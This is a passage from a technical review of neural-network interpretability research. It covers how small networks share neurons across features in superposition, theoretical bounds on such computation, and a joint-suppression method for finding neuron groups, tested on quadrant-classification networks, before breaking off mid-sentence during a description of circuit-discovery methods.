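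Codes are also only part of the solution. In networks with 32 neurons and four clauses, they formed mostly during the first pass through the data and stopped growing after the second, when the training error was still around 55 per cent. The error disappeared only when neurons with negative output weights developed a pattern of three negative input weights and one positive. For example, such a neuron might have input weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1. If all four variables are true, it outputs ReLU(1 + 2 − 3) = 0 and doesn't change the result. If one of the variables with a negative weight is false, it outputs 1 and lowers the result.

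The link between small codes and errors is a correlation. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by intervening on the network. They trained eight neurons on eight clauses with four variables each, then split every neuron into two, each keeping half of the original's inputs. After further training, the network had twice as many neurons but the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose from 78.7 per cent to 99.4 per cent when the split kept each clause's variables together, and to 88.7 per cent when the split was random.

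Random splitting helps because it separates features more often than it breaks them up. Two four-variable clauses collide in a neuron only if it keeps all eight of their inputs. With half the inputs per neuron and twice as many neurons, the expected number of such collisions falls to about 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128, of its original value. The number of neurons that keep all four inputs of a clause falls only to about 1/8. In Kong and colleagues' network, that leaves about one suitable neuron per clause on average, so a random split probably leaves some clauses with none. The experiment resembles the proposal in *Incidental polysemanticity* to duplicate shared neurons, and suggests that sharing reduced these crowded networks' accuracy.

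### Telling overlapping codes apart

A network that evaluates a formula doesn't have to identify which clause is true, because any true clause produces the same output. Adler and colleagues tested whether the codes still preserve this information, using a network with 128 inputs in a row and 128 hidden neurons. The network had to detect whether four consecutive inputs were all 1. The features are the 125 positions where such a run can start.

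After training on 10,000 examples, the network was 99 per cent accurate on new ones. Each position had a code of 12.77 neurons on average, and 70 neurons belonged to at least one code, so each of those neurons belonged to about 23 codes on average (125 × 12.77/70). Two codes shared 2.35 neurons on average, close to the 2.3 expected for random groups of the same size drawn from the 70 neurons. Each code therefore had about ten neurons that were not in a typical other code.

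The researchers tried to identify the runs from the activations of the coding neurons alone. They counted a run as present only if every neuron in its code exceeded a threshold calculated from the weights. Across 50 trained networks, this method found the exact set of runs, or correctly found none, for 82.6 per cent of inputs. It missed 7.7 per cent of the inputs that contained a run, while the network missed 1.7 per cent. So the codes preserve most of the information about position, even though training rewarded only a yes-or-no answer.

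### How few neurons can compute many features

The failure at one clause per neuron is a property of these trained networks. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) show how far sharing can go in principle. They consider a network that must output F features, each the AND of two inputs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. If the number of layers and the precision of the weights are fixed, the number of neurons N must grow at least as fast as

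√(F log F),

and a network they construct needs only on the order of √F log F. Put the other way round, N neurons can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features. Storing features without computing anything can take as few as log F neurons, again up to a constant factor.

The lower bound comes from counting the information in the weights. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of F pairs in any order, so the weights alone must specify the list and its order. A million outputs can appear in 1,000,000! different orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A network with two N × N layers and four bits per weight holds 8N² bits, so it needs at least about 1,520 neurons, compared with a million if each feature had its own neuron. The bound grows roughly with the square root of F because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons.

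Shared codes can come close to this bound. The construction assigns each output a random group of neurons and connects both of its inputs to that group. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. Two random groups of 20 among 1,500 neurons share only 0.27 neurons on average, so two active inputs from different pairs may activate a neuron or two by accident. Averaging over the whole group makes each accidental activation small, and a threshold removes it before the next layer, so errors don't accumulate with depth.

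This works only if few inputs are active. Suppose the six-neuron example computes its features in this way, where A is the AND of x₁ and x₂, B is the AND of x₃ and x₄, and C is the AND of x₅ and x₆. If x₁ and x₃ are active, only the shared neuron 3 responds, and the readouts for A and B are both 1/3. But if x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ are active, neurons 1 to 6 output 2, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0. The readouts for B and C are then both 1, although only A is true. The basic construction allows at most two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies its size by about v2ᵛ log m, where m is the number of inputs. For v = 10, v2ᵛ alone is 10,240.

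Inputs that contribute to many outputs are also a problem, because they connect to too many groups. When an input contributes to more than F^(1/4) outputs, where F is the number of features (about 32 outputs for a million features), Adler and Shavit use a different code. They give each such input its own group of neurons, and the network computes the AND of two such inputs from the neurons their groups share.

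The bounds apply to architectures that must handle a whole family of tasks. Shi and colleagues point out that a network for one task can be smaller. For example, Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that if each input arrives separately, a layer can make every possible AND of d inputs readable with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log d. But that power is eight, and (log₂ d)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, so the result has little bearing on networks of practical size.

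The required width also depends on how errors are counted and how the output bias is set. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions a random code for m features needs if separate output units are to read every pairwise AND from it. With k features active, and k growing much more slowly than m, the number ranges from 2k log m to 16k log m. The lower figure applies if all outputs must be correct with high probability and the bias is chosen well. The higher figure applies if the expected number of errors must approach zero and the bias is fixed halfway between one active input and two. Limiting the expected number of errors takes more dimensions because the outputs share features, so one unlucky input can cause many errors at once.

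These proofs use hand-designed or random codes and do not show that training would find them. An early claim that training does find such codes was based on a network with 100 features and 50 neurons that had to output the ReLU of each feature. According to Shi and colleagues, a later study traced the network's advantage to an unintended term in the task that mixed the features linearly, and found that the advantage disappeared without it.

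Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100, though it typically underestimated their strength by about a fifth. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ when squared, but as much as 16 when raised to the fourth power, so the fourth power favors small errors on many features over dropping some features completely.

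The resulting network had overlapping neuron groups like those in the constructions. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. To confirm that the groups identify the features, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. The output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is stronger evidence of shared codes than the Boolean networks provide, because this network had twice as many features as neurons, but it comes from a single artificial task.

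### From one layer to the next

In the Boolean networks, the output neuron only adds up the evidence from all the codes, which amounts to an OR, but a deeper layer has to combine particular features. Adler and colleagues propose that the deeper layer's weight matrix W is approximately a product CD, where D turns the codes of the layer below back into separate features and C assigns the results to new codes.

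In the six-neuron example, D would average the neurons of each code. To detect A and B together, a neuron in the next layer can add the readouts for A and B and subtract 2. The readouts sum to 8/3 when both features are active and 10/3 when C is active as well. In every other case the sum is at most 2, so the neuron responds only when A and B are both present. Its weights from neurons 1 to 6 are 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Neuron 3 has the largest weight because A and B share it. The new feature depends on two codes that together use five neurons, but someone who looked only at these six weights could easily conclude that it depends mainly on neuron 3.

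Adler and colleagues tested the idea on networks whose inputs first passed through a fixed mixing matrix. The first-layer weights looked random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix revealed the familiar codes. Networks with several outputs also used codes, as long as they had enough neurons. With 32 hidden neurons and eight clauses per output, a network with two outputs got both right on 97.3 per cent of test inputs, and a network with three got all three right on 95.1 per cent. With four outputs, there were as many clauses as neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third.

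Each of these tests used information that we don't have for a language model. The researchers knew the mixing matrix, the inputs had fixed true-or-false meanings, and they needed the formula itself to count the codes for four-variable clauses. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer with at most 128 neurons. For deeper layers, someone would first have to find which features the layer below represents and which neurons carry them. Adler and colleagues have no general method for this, though they suggest a sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate D.

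## Finding neuron groups by joint suppression: the method

Bleher looks for neuron groups in a network's activations instead of its weights. He takes a network and a set of inputs that have something in common, gradually suppresses one or more neurons, and records which other neurons change.

If several neurons carry a feature together, removing that feature from the input should change all of them and leave most other neurons unchanged. So if suppressing a group of neurons also suppresses another neuron, that neuron probably carries the same polytopic feature as the group. Suppressing a polysemantic neuron should affect several groups.

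Suppressing neurons together can reveal effects that suppressing them separately misses, because one neuron can substitute for another. Suppose part of a network outputs 1 when either of two neurons is active. If both are active, suppressing one changes nothing, but suppressing both turns the output off. A researcher who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that neither contributes.

### Why not set the activations to zero?

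Researchers usually suppress a neuron by overwriting its activation and running the later layers on the new value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the common replacement values. The simplest is zero. The neuron's activation on a different input, or its average over many inputs, keeps the network closer to its usual states.

A small network that Bleher built by hand shows what can go wrong with zeros. It sorts points (x, y) by quadrant. Each of its four first-layer neurons detects one sign of one coordinate:

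x⁺ = ReLU(x), x⁻ = ReLU(−x), y⁺ = ReLU(y), y⁻ = ReLU(−y).

The second layer has one neuron per quadrant. Those for the first quadrant (upper right) and the second (upper left) are

Q₁ = ReLU(x⁺ + y⁺ − 1.25x⁻ − 1.25y⁻)

Q₂ = ReLU(x⁻ + y⁺ − 1.25x⁺ − 1.25y⁻).

At the input (2, 2), x⁺ and y⁺ are both 2 and Q₁ is 4. Overwriting Q₁ with zero leaves the two detectors at 2. No input can put the network in this state, because Q₁ equals the sum of the two detectors whenever both are active. Bleher calls the set of states that some input can produce the neural manifold. He objects to zeroing because it takes the network off this manifold, though it doesn't always do so. For example, zeroing x⁺ at (2, 2) gives exactly the state that the network reaches at (0, 2).

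States off the manifold can mislead because they may activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example with two inputs from class A and two from class B. One of the network's ReLU neurons is inactive for all four. They add the average difference between the classes to the activations for a B input, a common way to test whether a direction encodes the class. For one of the B inputs, the network's answer changes to A as hoped, but only because the inactive neuron has turned on, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use for any of the four original inputs.

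The inserted value can also act as a misleading signal. In the quadrant network, for example, a zero for x⁺ means that x isn't positive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and reduces it by inserting the constant that damages the network's performance least.

How harmful this is depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues point out that an unnatural state is harmless to many claims if the next layer's weights cancel the change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed neurons and larger components in five language models to see whether different tasks depend on different parts. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments using average activations instead of zeros.

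But zeroing is also of limited use for finding whole groups, because it affects only later layers. Zeroing Q₁, for example, can never show that Q₁ belongs with x⁺ and y⁺. Bleher also notes that intervening on single neurons links each of them to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the network's architecture.

### Moving the input

Bleher's alternative is coherent counterfactual ablation. It changes the input until the chosen neurons turn off and runs the unaltered network on every changed input, so the network never leaves its manifold. The word "counterfactual" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. Here it refers to what the other neurons would have done if the chosen ones had been off, given what the network did on the original input.

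Many changes to the input would turn off x⁺ at (2, 2). Moving to (0, 2) would do it, but so would moving to (−1, −3), which would also change nearly everything else. Bleher's method therefore moves the input as little as possible while making the neurons it is suppressing decrease at equal rates.

Let P be the group to suppress, and let m be the number of its neurons that are still active. The Jacobian J is a table with a row for each of these neurons and a column for each input coordinate. Each entry gives the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that coordinate. If the input moves with velocity v, the activations change at the rates Jv, so the first rule requires

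Jv = −(1, …, 1)/√m.

The factor √m only sets the overall speed. Many velocities may satisfy this equation, or none. The method uses

v = −J⁺(1, …, 1)/√m,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. This gives the shortest velocity that satisfies the equation. If none does, it gives the shortest of those that come closest.

Different inputs need different amounts of movement, so the method measures progress by the share of activation it has removed:

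s = 1 − T(x)/T(x₀),

where T is the total activation of the neurons in P and x₀ is the original input. At s = 0 nothing has changed, at s = 0.5 half the activation is gone, and at s = 1 every neuron in P is off. The program moves the input in small steps and recalculates the velocity after each one. A neuron that reaches zero drops out of the equation, and the rest continue.

At (2, 2), the input has to move straight left for x⁺ and Q₁ to fall at the same rate. Ordinary gradient descent on their sum would move it in the direction (−2, −1). That would lower Q₁ faster than x⁺ and also reduce y⁺, which is not in the group. If we add y⁺ to the group, the three activations can't all fall at the same rate, because Q₁ = x⁺ + y⁺. The pseudoinverse then moves the input along the diagonal, so x⁺ and y⁺ each fall at two thirds of the requested rate and Q₁ falls at four thirds.

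The Jacobian changes abruptly where a neuron switches on or off. At such a boundary, the method calculates a velocity for each neighbouring region and keeps only the velocities that point into their own region. If several remain, it takes the shortest. Sometimes none remains, and the path stops even though other inputs would turn the whole group off. Some groups cannot be turned off by any input. For example, at least one of ReLU(x) and ReLU(2 − x) is active for every x.

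### Suppressing neurons at (2, 2)

Suppressing x⁺ alone moves the input from (2, 2) to (0, 2):

| s | Input | x⁺ | y⁺ | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (1.6, 2) | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Q₁ falls from 4 to 2, as expected if it shares a feature with x⁺. The detector y⁺ stays at 2 because it depends only on the other coordinate. Q₂ is off at first because x⁺ inhibits it, but it switches on after s = 0.2, well before the input reaches the edge of the second quadrant.

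Suppressing Q₁ instead moves the input along the diagonal to (0, 0) and lowers both x⁺ and y⁺ to zero. The detectors fall because the smallest input change that turns Q₁ off reduces both coordinates, even though the network has no connection from Q₁ back to them. Suppressing Q₁ thus links it to both of its inputs, which zeroing could not do.

We can calculate the effect of suppressing a single neuron directly, as long as no neuron switches on or off. Let gₚ be the Jacobian row for the suppressed neuron and g_q the row for another neuron. For each unit by which the suppressed neuron falls, the other falls by

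(gₚ · g_q)/‖gₚ‖².

The rows for x⁺ and Q₁ are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their dot product is 1. Q₁ therefore falls by 1 for each unit of x⁺, and x⁺ falls by ½ for each unit of Q₁. The dot product for x⁺ and y⁺ is zero, so neither affects the other.

The path bends when a neuron switches on. Starting from (2, 2.4), just above the diagonal, suppressing Q₁ moves the input parallel to the diagonal at first. Q₂ switches on at about s = 0.18. At about s = 0.91 the input reaches (0, 0.4) and crosses into the second quadrant, where x⁻ starts to inhibit Q₁. The row for Q₁ changes from (1, 1) to (1.25, 1), and the path turns slightly and continues to about (−0.20, 0.24). From (2, 2), the same suppression never switches on Q₂ or x⁻. A single input can illustrate the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the full complex, which depends on how a whole set of inputs behaves.

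Which neurons change also depends on how we measure the size of a movement. Suppose we divide all values of y by ten before giving them to the network and multiply the corresponding weights by ten. The network classifies every point as before, but the row for Q₁ at (2, 2) is now (1, 10). The smallest movement at first lowers Q₁ almost entirely through y⁺, and x⁺ hardly changes. The choice of input units can therefore make one neuron appear to be a closer partner of Q₁ than another.

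The neural manifold contains the network's response to every possible input, including unrealistic ones. This hardly matters in the quadrant task, where any point in the plane is a reasonable input. It matters more for an image classifier, which also accepts noise, because the smallest change to the pixels that turns off a neuron might produce an image unlike any photograph. Synthetic images for neurons in InceptionV1 had a similar problem until researchers added constraints. Grant and colleagues apply a stricter standard by comparing the altered states with those the network reaches on its actual data.

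### Deciding whether another neuron has changed

Bleher's method repeats the suppression for each input in a set and tests whether a target neuron outside P changes consistently. The inputs should share a feature. To study the first quadrant, for example, Bleher draws random points until he has 128 for which the cosine between the network's output and a pure first-quadrant answer is at least 0.99.

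For each point, the change in the target neuron q is

Δ = a_q(x₀) − a_q(x),

where x is the input after suppression. Some neurons have much larger activations than others, so the change has to exceed a margin that depends on the target:

margin = ε × max(SD_q, 0.05 × mean SD).

SD_q is the standard deviation of the target's activations over the original inputs, the mean is over all hidden neurons, and ε = 0.01. A target with a standard deviation of 0.8 has a margin of 0.008. The second term matters for neurons like Q₂ that are silent on the original inputs and so have a standard deviation of zero. Without it, even the smallest change in these neurons would count.

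The method then applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes of the changes only to rank them. Suppose a target with a margin of 0.01 falls by 2.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 on five inputs. Subtracting the margin leaves four positive numbers and −0.01, which is the smallest in size and gets rank 1. The positive numbers get ranks 2 to 5, which add up to 14 out of a possible 15. If each number were equally likely to be positive or negative, two of the 32 possible combinations of signs would give a sum of at least 14, so the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A second test looks for increases beyond the margin in the same way, and the method uses the smaller of the two p-values.

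Increases count as well as decreases, so in the worked example the rise of Q₂ would be evidence of a link from x⁺ to Q₂, just as the fall of Q₁ is for a link from x⁺ to Q₁. But only the fall fits the idea that two neurons carry the same feature. Q₂ rises because the input is approaching another quadrant.

With many candidate links, some would pass a test at α = 0.01 by chance. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing α by the number of candidates. The quadrant network has eight hidden neurons, which make 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, so a link between two neurons needs a p-value of at most 0.01/56, or about 0.00018. With B inputs, the p-value can't be smaller than 2⁻ᴮ, the probability that all the signs agree by chance, so fewer than 13 inputs would give no links.

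In practice the test needs more inputs, because a target may change on only some of them. The test effectively compares the margin with the median of all pairwise averages of the changes. Suppose a proportion ρ of the inputs produces a large change and the rest produce none. The average of a pair is large if at least one of its members is large, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)². This exceeds one half only if ρ is above 0.29. The test will therefore miss a target that changes strongly on only a quarter of the inputs, however many inputs there are. If half the inputs produce a large change, about 70 inputs are enough to detect the link half the time.

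Bleher chose the settings by building complexes for two handcrafted networks, with one set of inputs for each quadrant. All eight complexes contained the same groups with 128 inputs as with 512, but only two did with 64. At 128 inputs, α = 0.01 was the strictest of three levels that didn't lose any groups. With 512 inputs, any ε between 0.001 and 0.2 gave the same result. Setting ε to zero produced 28 to 90 links and larger groups per complex, compared with 6 to 16 otherwise, because the test then counted tiny changes. The p-values of accepted and rejected links in these networks were several orders of magnitude apart, so the settings were unusually easy to get right.

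The p-values are only approximate. The signed-rank test assumes that the changes are distributed symmetrically around their centre, and a neuron that responds to only some inputs breaks this assumption. Bleher also applies the correction separately to links, groups of three and so on, so the probability of an error somewhere in the complex can exceed 1 per cent.

### From links to larger groups

The method builds larger groups from the accepted links. In topological terms, an ordered group of neurons is a directed simplex. Its dimension is one less than the number of neurons, so a single neuron has dimension 0, a link has dimension 1 and a group of three has dimension 2. Removing some of the neurons and keeping the rest in order gives a face. A directed simplicial complex is a collection of directed simplices that contains all their faces.

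Bleher's method builds the complex one dimension at a time:

1. Start with all the hidden neurons.
2. Test every ordered pair by suppressing one neuron and observing the other.
3. Extend each accepted group by one neuron. If all the faces of the new group are already in the complex, suppress the old group together and test whether the added neuron changes.
4. Repeat with the larger groups until no new group passes or the groups reach a chosen size.

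For example, the group (x⁺, Q₁, Q₂) requires links from x⁺ to Q₁, from x⁺ to Q₂ and from Q₁ to Q₂. If all three exist, the method suppresses x⁺ and Q₁ together and observes Q₂. Starting from (2, 2), this moves the input to the left and switches on Q₂ at about s = 0.13. When the input reaches (0, 2), x⁺ is off but Q₁ is still at 2. The method then suppresses Q₁ alone, and the path ends at about (−0.98, 1.22).

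Each group also gets a filtration value, which records how much suppression it takes before the group appears. The method evaluates the test at s = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. It then finds the smallest value, s*, from which the target's change remains significant all the way to full suppression. The filtration value of a group σ is

f(σ) = max(s*, largest f among its faces).

Suppose a group of three has s* = 0.1 and its links have filtration values of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.7. The group's filtration value is 0.7, because a group can't appear before its faces. A low value indicates a close connection between the neurons, but a high value may mean only that the input had to change a lot to have any effect on the target.

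Neuroscientists have used similar complexes to study brains. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (Reimann, Nolte and colleagues, 2017) represents the connections in a local network of the neocortex as a directed graph and analyses it with algebraic topology. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* describes a common way of building a complex from a graph, in which every set of neurons that are all connected to one another becomes a group, so the complex contains no more information than the graph. In Bleher's complex, three neurons with links between every pair form a group only if suppressing two of them together also changes the third.

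However, passing this joint test doesn't prove that the neurons interact. Suppressing x⁺ and Q₁ together switches on Q₂, but so does suppressing x⁺ alone. Bleher acknowledges that the test checks only whether the joint suppression has an effect, without comparing it with the effects of suppressing each neuron alone. A test for interaction would need that comparison, as in the four-condition experiment described earlier.

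The requirement that all faces be present can also hide real joint effects. In the earlier example, either of two neurons was enough to keep an output on, so suppressing only one had no effect. Neither neuron would be linked to the output, so the method would never suppress the two together. The method therefore misses the clearest cases in which joint suppression reveals something that single suppression can't.

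### Recognising a shared neuron

A group is maximal if no larger group in the complex contains it. If each maximal group corresponded to one feature, a neuron shared by several features would belong to several maximal groups. For example, if the maximal groups were the three codes in the previous section's six-neuron example, neurons 1, 3 and 5 would each belong to two groups.

Counting all groups would be misleading, because a large group has many faces that would each be counted too. A neuron whose only maximal group has four members belongs to eight groups, including all the faces that contain it and the neuron itself. A neuron that links two otherwise separate pairs belongs to only three groups, even though it is in two maximal groups rather than one.

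Even the number of maximal groups can overstate how many features share a neuron. The joint test ignores the order in which the method suppressed the neurons, so (x⁺, Q₁, Q₂) and (Q₁, x⁺, Q₂) involve the same suppression and have the same p-value. If both have all their faces, they enter the complex as two groups. It would make more sense to count each set of neurons once.

Bleher also suggests that many outgoing links could be a sign of polysemanticity. But in the worked example, x⁺ affects both Q₁ and Q₂, although it detects only the sign of x. The number of links alone doesn't show whether a neuron has several because it carries several features or because suppressing it moves the input from one class to another.

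### The cost of testing groups

A researcher could suppress any set of neurons and look for an effect on any other set. Each neuron would be in the suppressed set, the target set or neither, so the number of combinations grows as O(3ᴺ) for N neurons. Bleher's method looks for an effect on only one neuron at a time and extends groups gradually. If it suppresses at most k neurons together, the number of candidates grows as O(Nᵏ⁺¹).

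| Hidden neurons | Candidates with one suppressed neuron | Candidates with two | 3ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 336 | 6,561 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | about 1 billion | about 10⁴⁷⁷ |

The saving depends on keeping k small. All eight neurons of the quadrant network can be ordered in 40,320 ways, far more than 3⁸ (6,561). In practice, the method tests few candidates because most lack a face. When Bleher varied the settings on the handcrafted networks, no dimension required more than 104 tests, and computing one complex took about a minute on a single processor.

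Features that use more neurons would make this much harder. In the network that computed 100 features with 50 neurons, each feature used five to seven neurons, and 50 neurons can form about 500 billion ordered groups of seven. Requiring all faces would eliminate many of these groups, but it helps least when a feature's neurons are all linked to one another, because seven such neurons could enter the complex in as many as 5,040 orders.

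Memory is another constraint. For each suppressed group, the method stores the activation of every hidden neuron for 128 inputs at 1,001 values of s. This comes to about 1 million numbers for eight neurons and 128 million for 1,000.

Bleher suggests ways to reduce the number of candidates in larger networks. A researcher could test only neurons in a few adjacent layers, neurons that another method has identified as important for a task, or groups that a hypothesis about the network predicts. The researcher could also treat a set of neurons as a single unit, but would first have to decide which neurons belong together.

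## Finding neuron groups by joint suppression: results on a four-quadrant task

Bleher tried the method on ten small networks that sort points in a plane by quadrant. He built two of them by hand, so he knew which neurons should belong together. He trained two others and left six with random weights as a control.

### Two handcrafted designs

Every network takes two coordinates between −3 and 3 as input, and has two hidden layers and four outputs, one per quadrant. One architecture, [2, 4, 4, 4], has four neurons in each hidden layer, while the other, [2, 3, 4, 4], has three in the first and four in the second.

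The handcrafted [2, 4, 4, 4] network is the one from the worked example, with a detector for each sign of each coordinate and then a neuron for each quadrant. It classifies all 1,000 test points correctly. Bleher calls it monosemantic, and he calls the handcrafted [2, 3, 4, 4] network polysemantic because its three first-layer neurons all mix the coordinates:

d₁ = ReLU(x + y), d₂ = ReLU(y − x), d₃ = ReLU(−x − y).

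These neurons point towards the first, second and third quadrants, and three neurons in the second layer copy them. The fourth quadrant has no first-layer neuron of its own. Its second-layer neuron responds when the other three are quiet:

F = ReLU(2 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃).

At (2, −2), d₁, d₂ and d₃ are all zero and F is 2, so the network correctly classifies the point as fourth quadrant. At (2.5, −0.5), d₁ is 2 and F is zero, so the network wrongly classifies the point as first quadrant. It classifies fourth-quadrant points correctly only where |x + y| is less than 1, which is five ninths of the quadrant's area. It also assigns some points near the origin from other quadrants to the fourth. Its overall accuracy is 0.866.

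As with single neurons, a 45° rotation of the features swaps the labels "monosemantic" and "polysemantic".

The two networks trained on two million random points each and reached accuracies of 0.997 and 0.999, so three first-layer neurons are enough for a much better solution than the handcrafted one. Neither network has the same structure as a handcrafted design. In each, two first-layer neurons depend mainly on one coordinate, and the rest depend on both.

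### What the groups contain

For the monosemantic design, the method found ten links and four groups of three (triangles) in every quadrant. The four complexes are identical once the neurons are relabelled to match a rotation of the plane, although Bleher drew the inputs for each quadrant separately. For first-quadrant inputs, the links are:

| Links | Share of suppression at which they appear | Reason |
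|---|---|---|
| x⁺ and Q₁, y⁺ and Q₁, each in both directions | below 0.01 | These neurons carry the first quadrant |
| x⁺ → Q₂, y⁺ → Q₄ | 0.17 for x⁺ → Q₂ | The input moves straight towards a neighbouring quadrant |
| Q₁ → Q₂, Q₁ → Q₄ | 0.84 for Q₁ → Q₂ | The input moves diagonally and nears a neighbour late |
| Q₁ → x⁻, Q₁ → y⁻ | 0.98 and 0.97 | The input crosses an axis just before Q₁ turns off |

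The four earliest links are exactly those that the design calls for. The other six describe how the input leaves the quadrant.

The triangles match the design less closely. They are (x⁺, Q₁, Q₂), (y⁺, Q₁, Q₄), and the same two with their first two neurons swapped, so each includes a neighbouring quadrant's neuron. The three neurons that carry the first quadrant, x⁺, y⁺ and Q₁, never appear as a group. The detectors x⁺ and y⁺ don't affect each other, so they have no link and the method never tests that triangle.

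The polysemantic design's complexes contain four to twelve links and two to four triangles. For first-quadrant inputs, the earliest links, again below 0.01, connect d₁ with its copy. Every triangle consists of a first-layer neuron, its copy and F. Some links to F reflect opposition between neurons rather than a shared feature. At (1.5, −1), for example, d₁ is 0.5 and F is 1.5. Suppressing F moves the input up and to the right until d₁ reaches 2, and the method records a link from F to d₁.

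### Trained and untrained networks

The complexes of the trained networks are larger. The counts below include single neurons and treat each ordering of the same neurons as separate. The last column covers three networks with different random weights.

| Architecture | Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 4, 4, 4] | 1 | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| | 2 | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
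| | 3 | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| | 4 | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |
| [2, 3, 4, 4] | 1 | 13 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 |
| | 2 | 17 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 |
| | 3 | 13 | 87 | 30, 10, 7 |
| | 4 | 23 | 32 | 19, 23, 19 |

The trained networks have up to 365 groups, compared with at most 23 in the handcrafted ones. In half of the trained cases, the largest groups have five neurons instead of three. Taken alone, these results would suggest that training spreads features over more neurons.

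The untrained networks don't support that reading. They classify about a quarter of the points correctly, and five of the six give the same answer everywhere. Yet for the [2, 4, 4, 4] architecture, five of the twelve untrained complexes are larger than the trained one for the same quadrant. For [2, 3, 4, 4], all twelve are smaller, but the largest has 327 groups, compared with 346 in the trained one. Three of the 24 untrained complexes also contain groups of five. Bleher concludes that neither the size of a complex nor the size of its largest groups shows that training produced the structure.

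Scores for sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend routinely comparing with randomly initialised networks. Bleher's control compares only the sizes of the complexes, because his measure of distance between complexes matches neurons by their position in the network, and neuron 3 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 3 in another. The trained complexes could still be organised differently from the untrained ones.

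The two-dimensional input probably explains much of the similarity. Suppressing one active neuron changes another unless the two respond to directions at right angles. In the handcrafted networks, many of these directions are at right angles by design, such as x⁺ and y⁺. Random weights almost never produce an exact right angle in a plane, so neurons that are active together tend to be linked whether or not they share a feature.

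The count also exaggerates the size of the large complexes, because it counts each ordering of the same neurons separately. Five neurons that are all linked to one another can be ordered in 120 ways. Together with their smaller groups, they would add 325 entries to the count but form only 31 different sets. The largest trained complex has exactly 120 groups of five, so a single set of five neurons could account for most of its 365 groups.

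The statistical settings also matter more in trained networks. The Bonferroni correction changed five of the eight trained complexes but none of the handcrafted ones. For third-quadrant inputs to the trained [2, 3, 4, 4] network, it reduced the links from 24 to 18 and the larger groups from 196 to 62. The six missing links had p-values between 0.0009 and 0.0054, above the corrected cutoff of 0.00024. The method doesn't test any larger group that contains a rejected link, so a few borderline decisions can change most of the complex.

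### Recognising a mixture of two quadrants

Bleher also built complexes for inputs near the border between two quadrants, where the network gives both nearly equal scores. He then checked whether the complex for such a mixture resembled the complexes for its two quadrants. The measure was the Jaccard distance,

1 − (number of groups in both complexes)/(number of groups in either),

averaged over all levels of suppression and without counting single neurons. Two complexes with 14 groups each, four of them shared, would be 1 − 4/24, or 0.83, apart.

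In both handcrafted networks, all four mixtures were closer to their own two quadrants than to the other two. In the monosemantic design, the mixtures were between 0.77 and 0.84 from their own quadrants and 0.997 from the others. In each trained network, only three of the four mixtures were closer to their own quadrants. In the trained [2, 4, 4, 4] network, for example, the mixture of the first and second quadrants was closer to the third quadrant than to the first.

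Three out of four is better than guessing, since a random choice of two quadrants would be right one time in six, but a simpler measure might do as well. For pure inputs, Bleher compared the Jaccard distance with the cosine distance between the neurons' average activations. Both measures ranked the six pairs of quadrants in the same order in the handcrafted polysemantic network and the trained network of the same architecture. In the monosemantic design, the cosine distance was more informative because it was larger for opposite quadrants than for neighbouring ones, while the Jaccard distance was 0.996 for every pair. Bleher did not make this comparison for the mixtures.

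The method also needs inputs that someone has already sorted. With 128 random points from all four quadrants, the complex of the monosemantic design had no links, because each suppression affected too few points. In the polysemantic design, the random points produced links to F from d₁ and its copy but not from d₃ and its copy, although the network treats the two pairs symmetrically. By chance, 70 points lay on the side where d₁ is active and 58 on the side where d₃ is active.

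### Agreement with circuit discovery

Circuit discovery is the established way to find which connections a network uses for a task. Its methods compare an ordinary input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal in one connection with its value on the corrupted input and measures how much further the output probabilities move from the original network's. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. For a task in which GPT-2 Small has to name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

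Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. The score of a connection is

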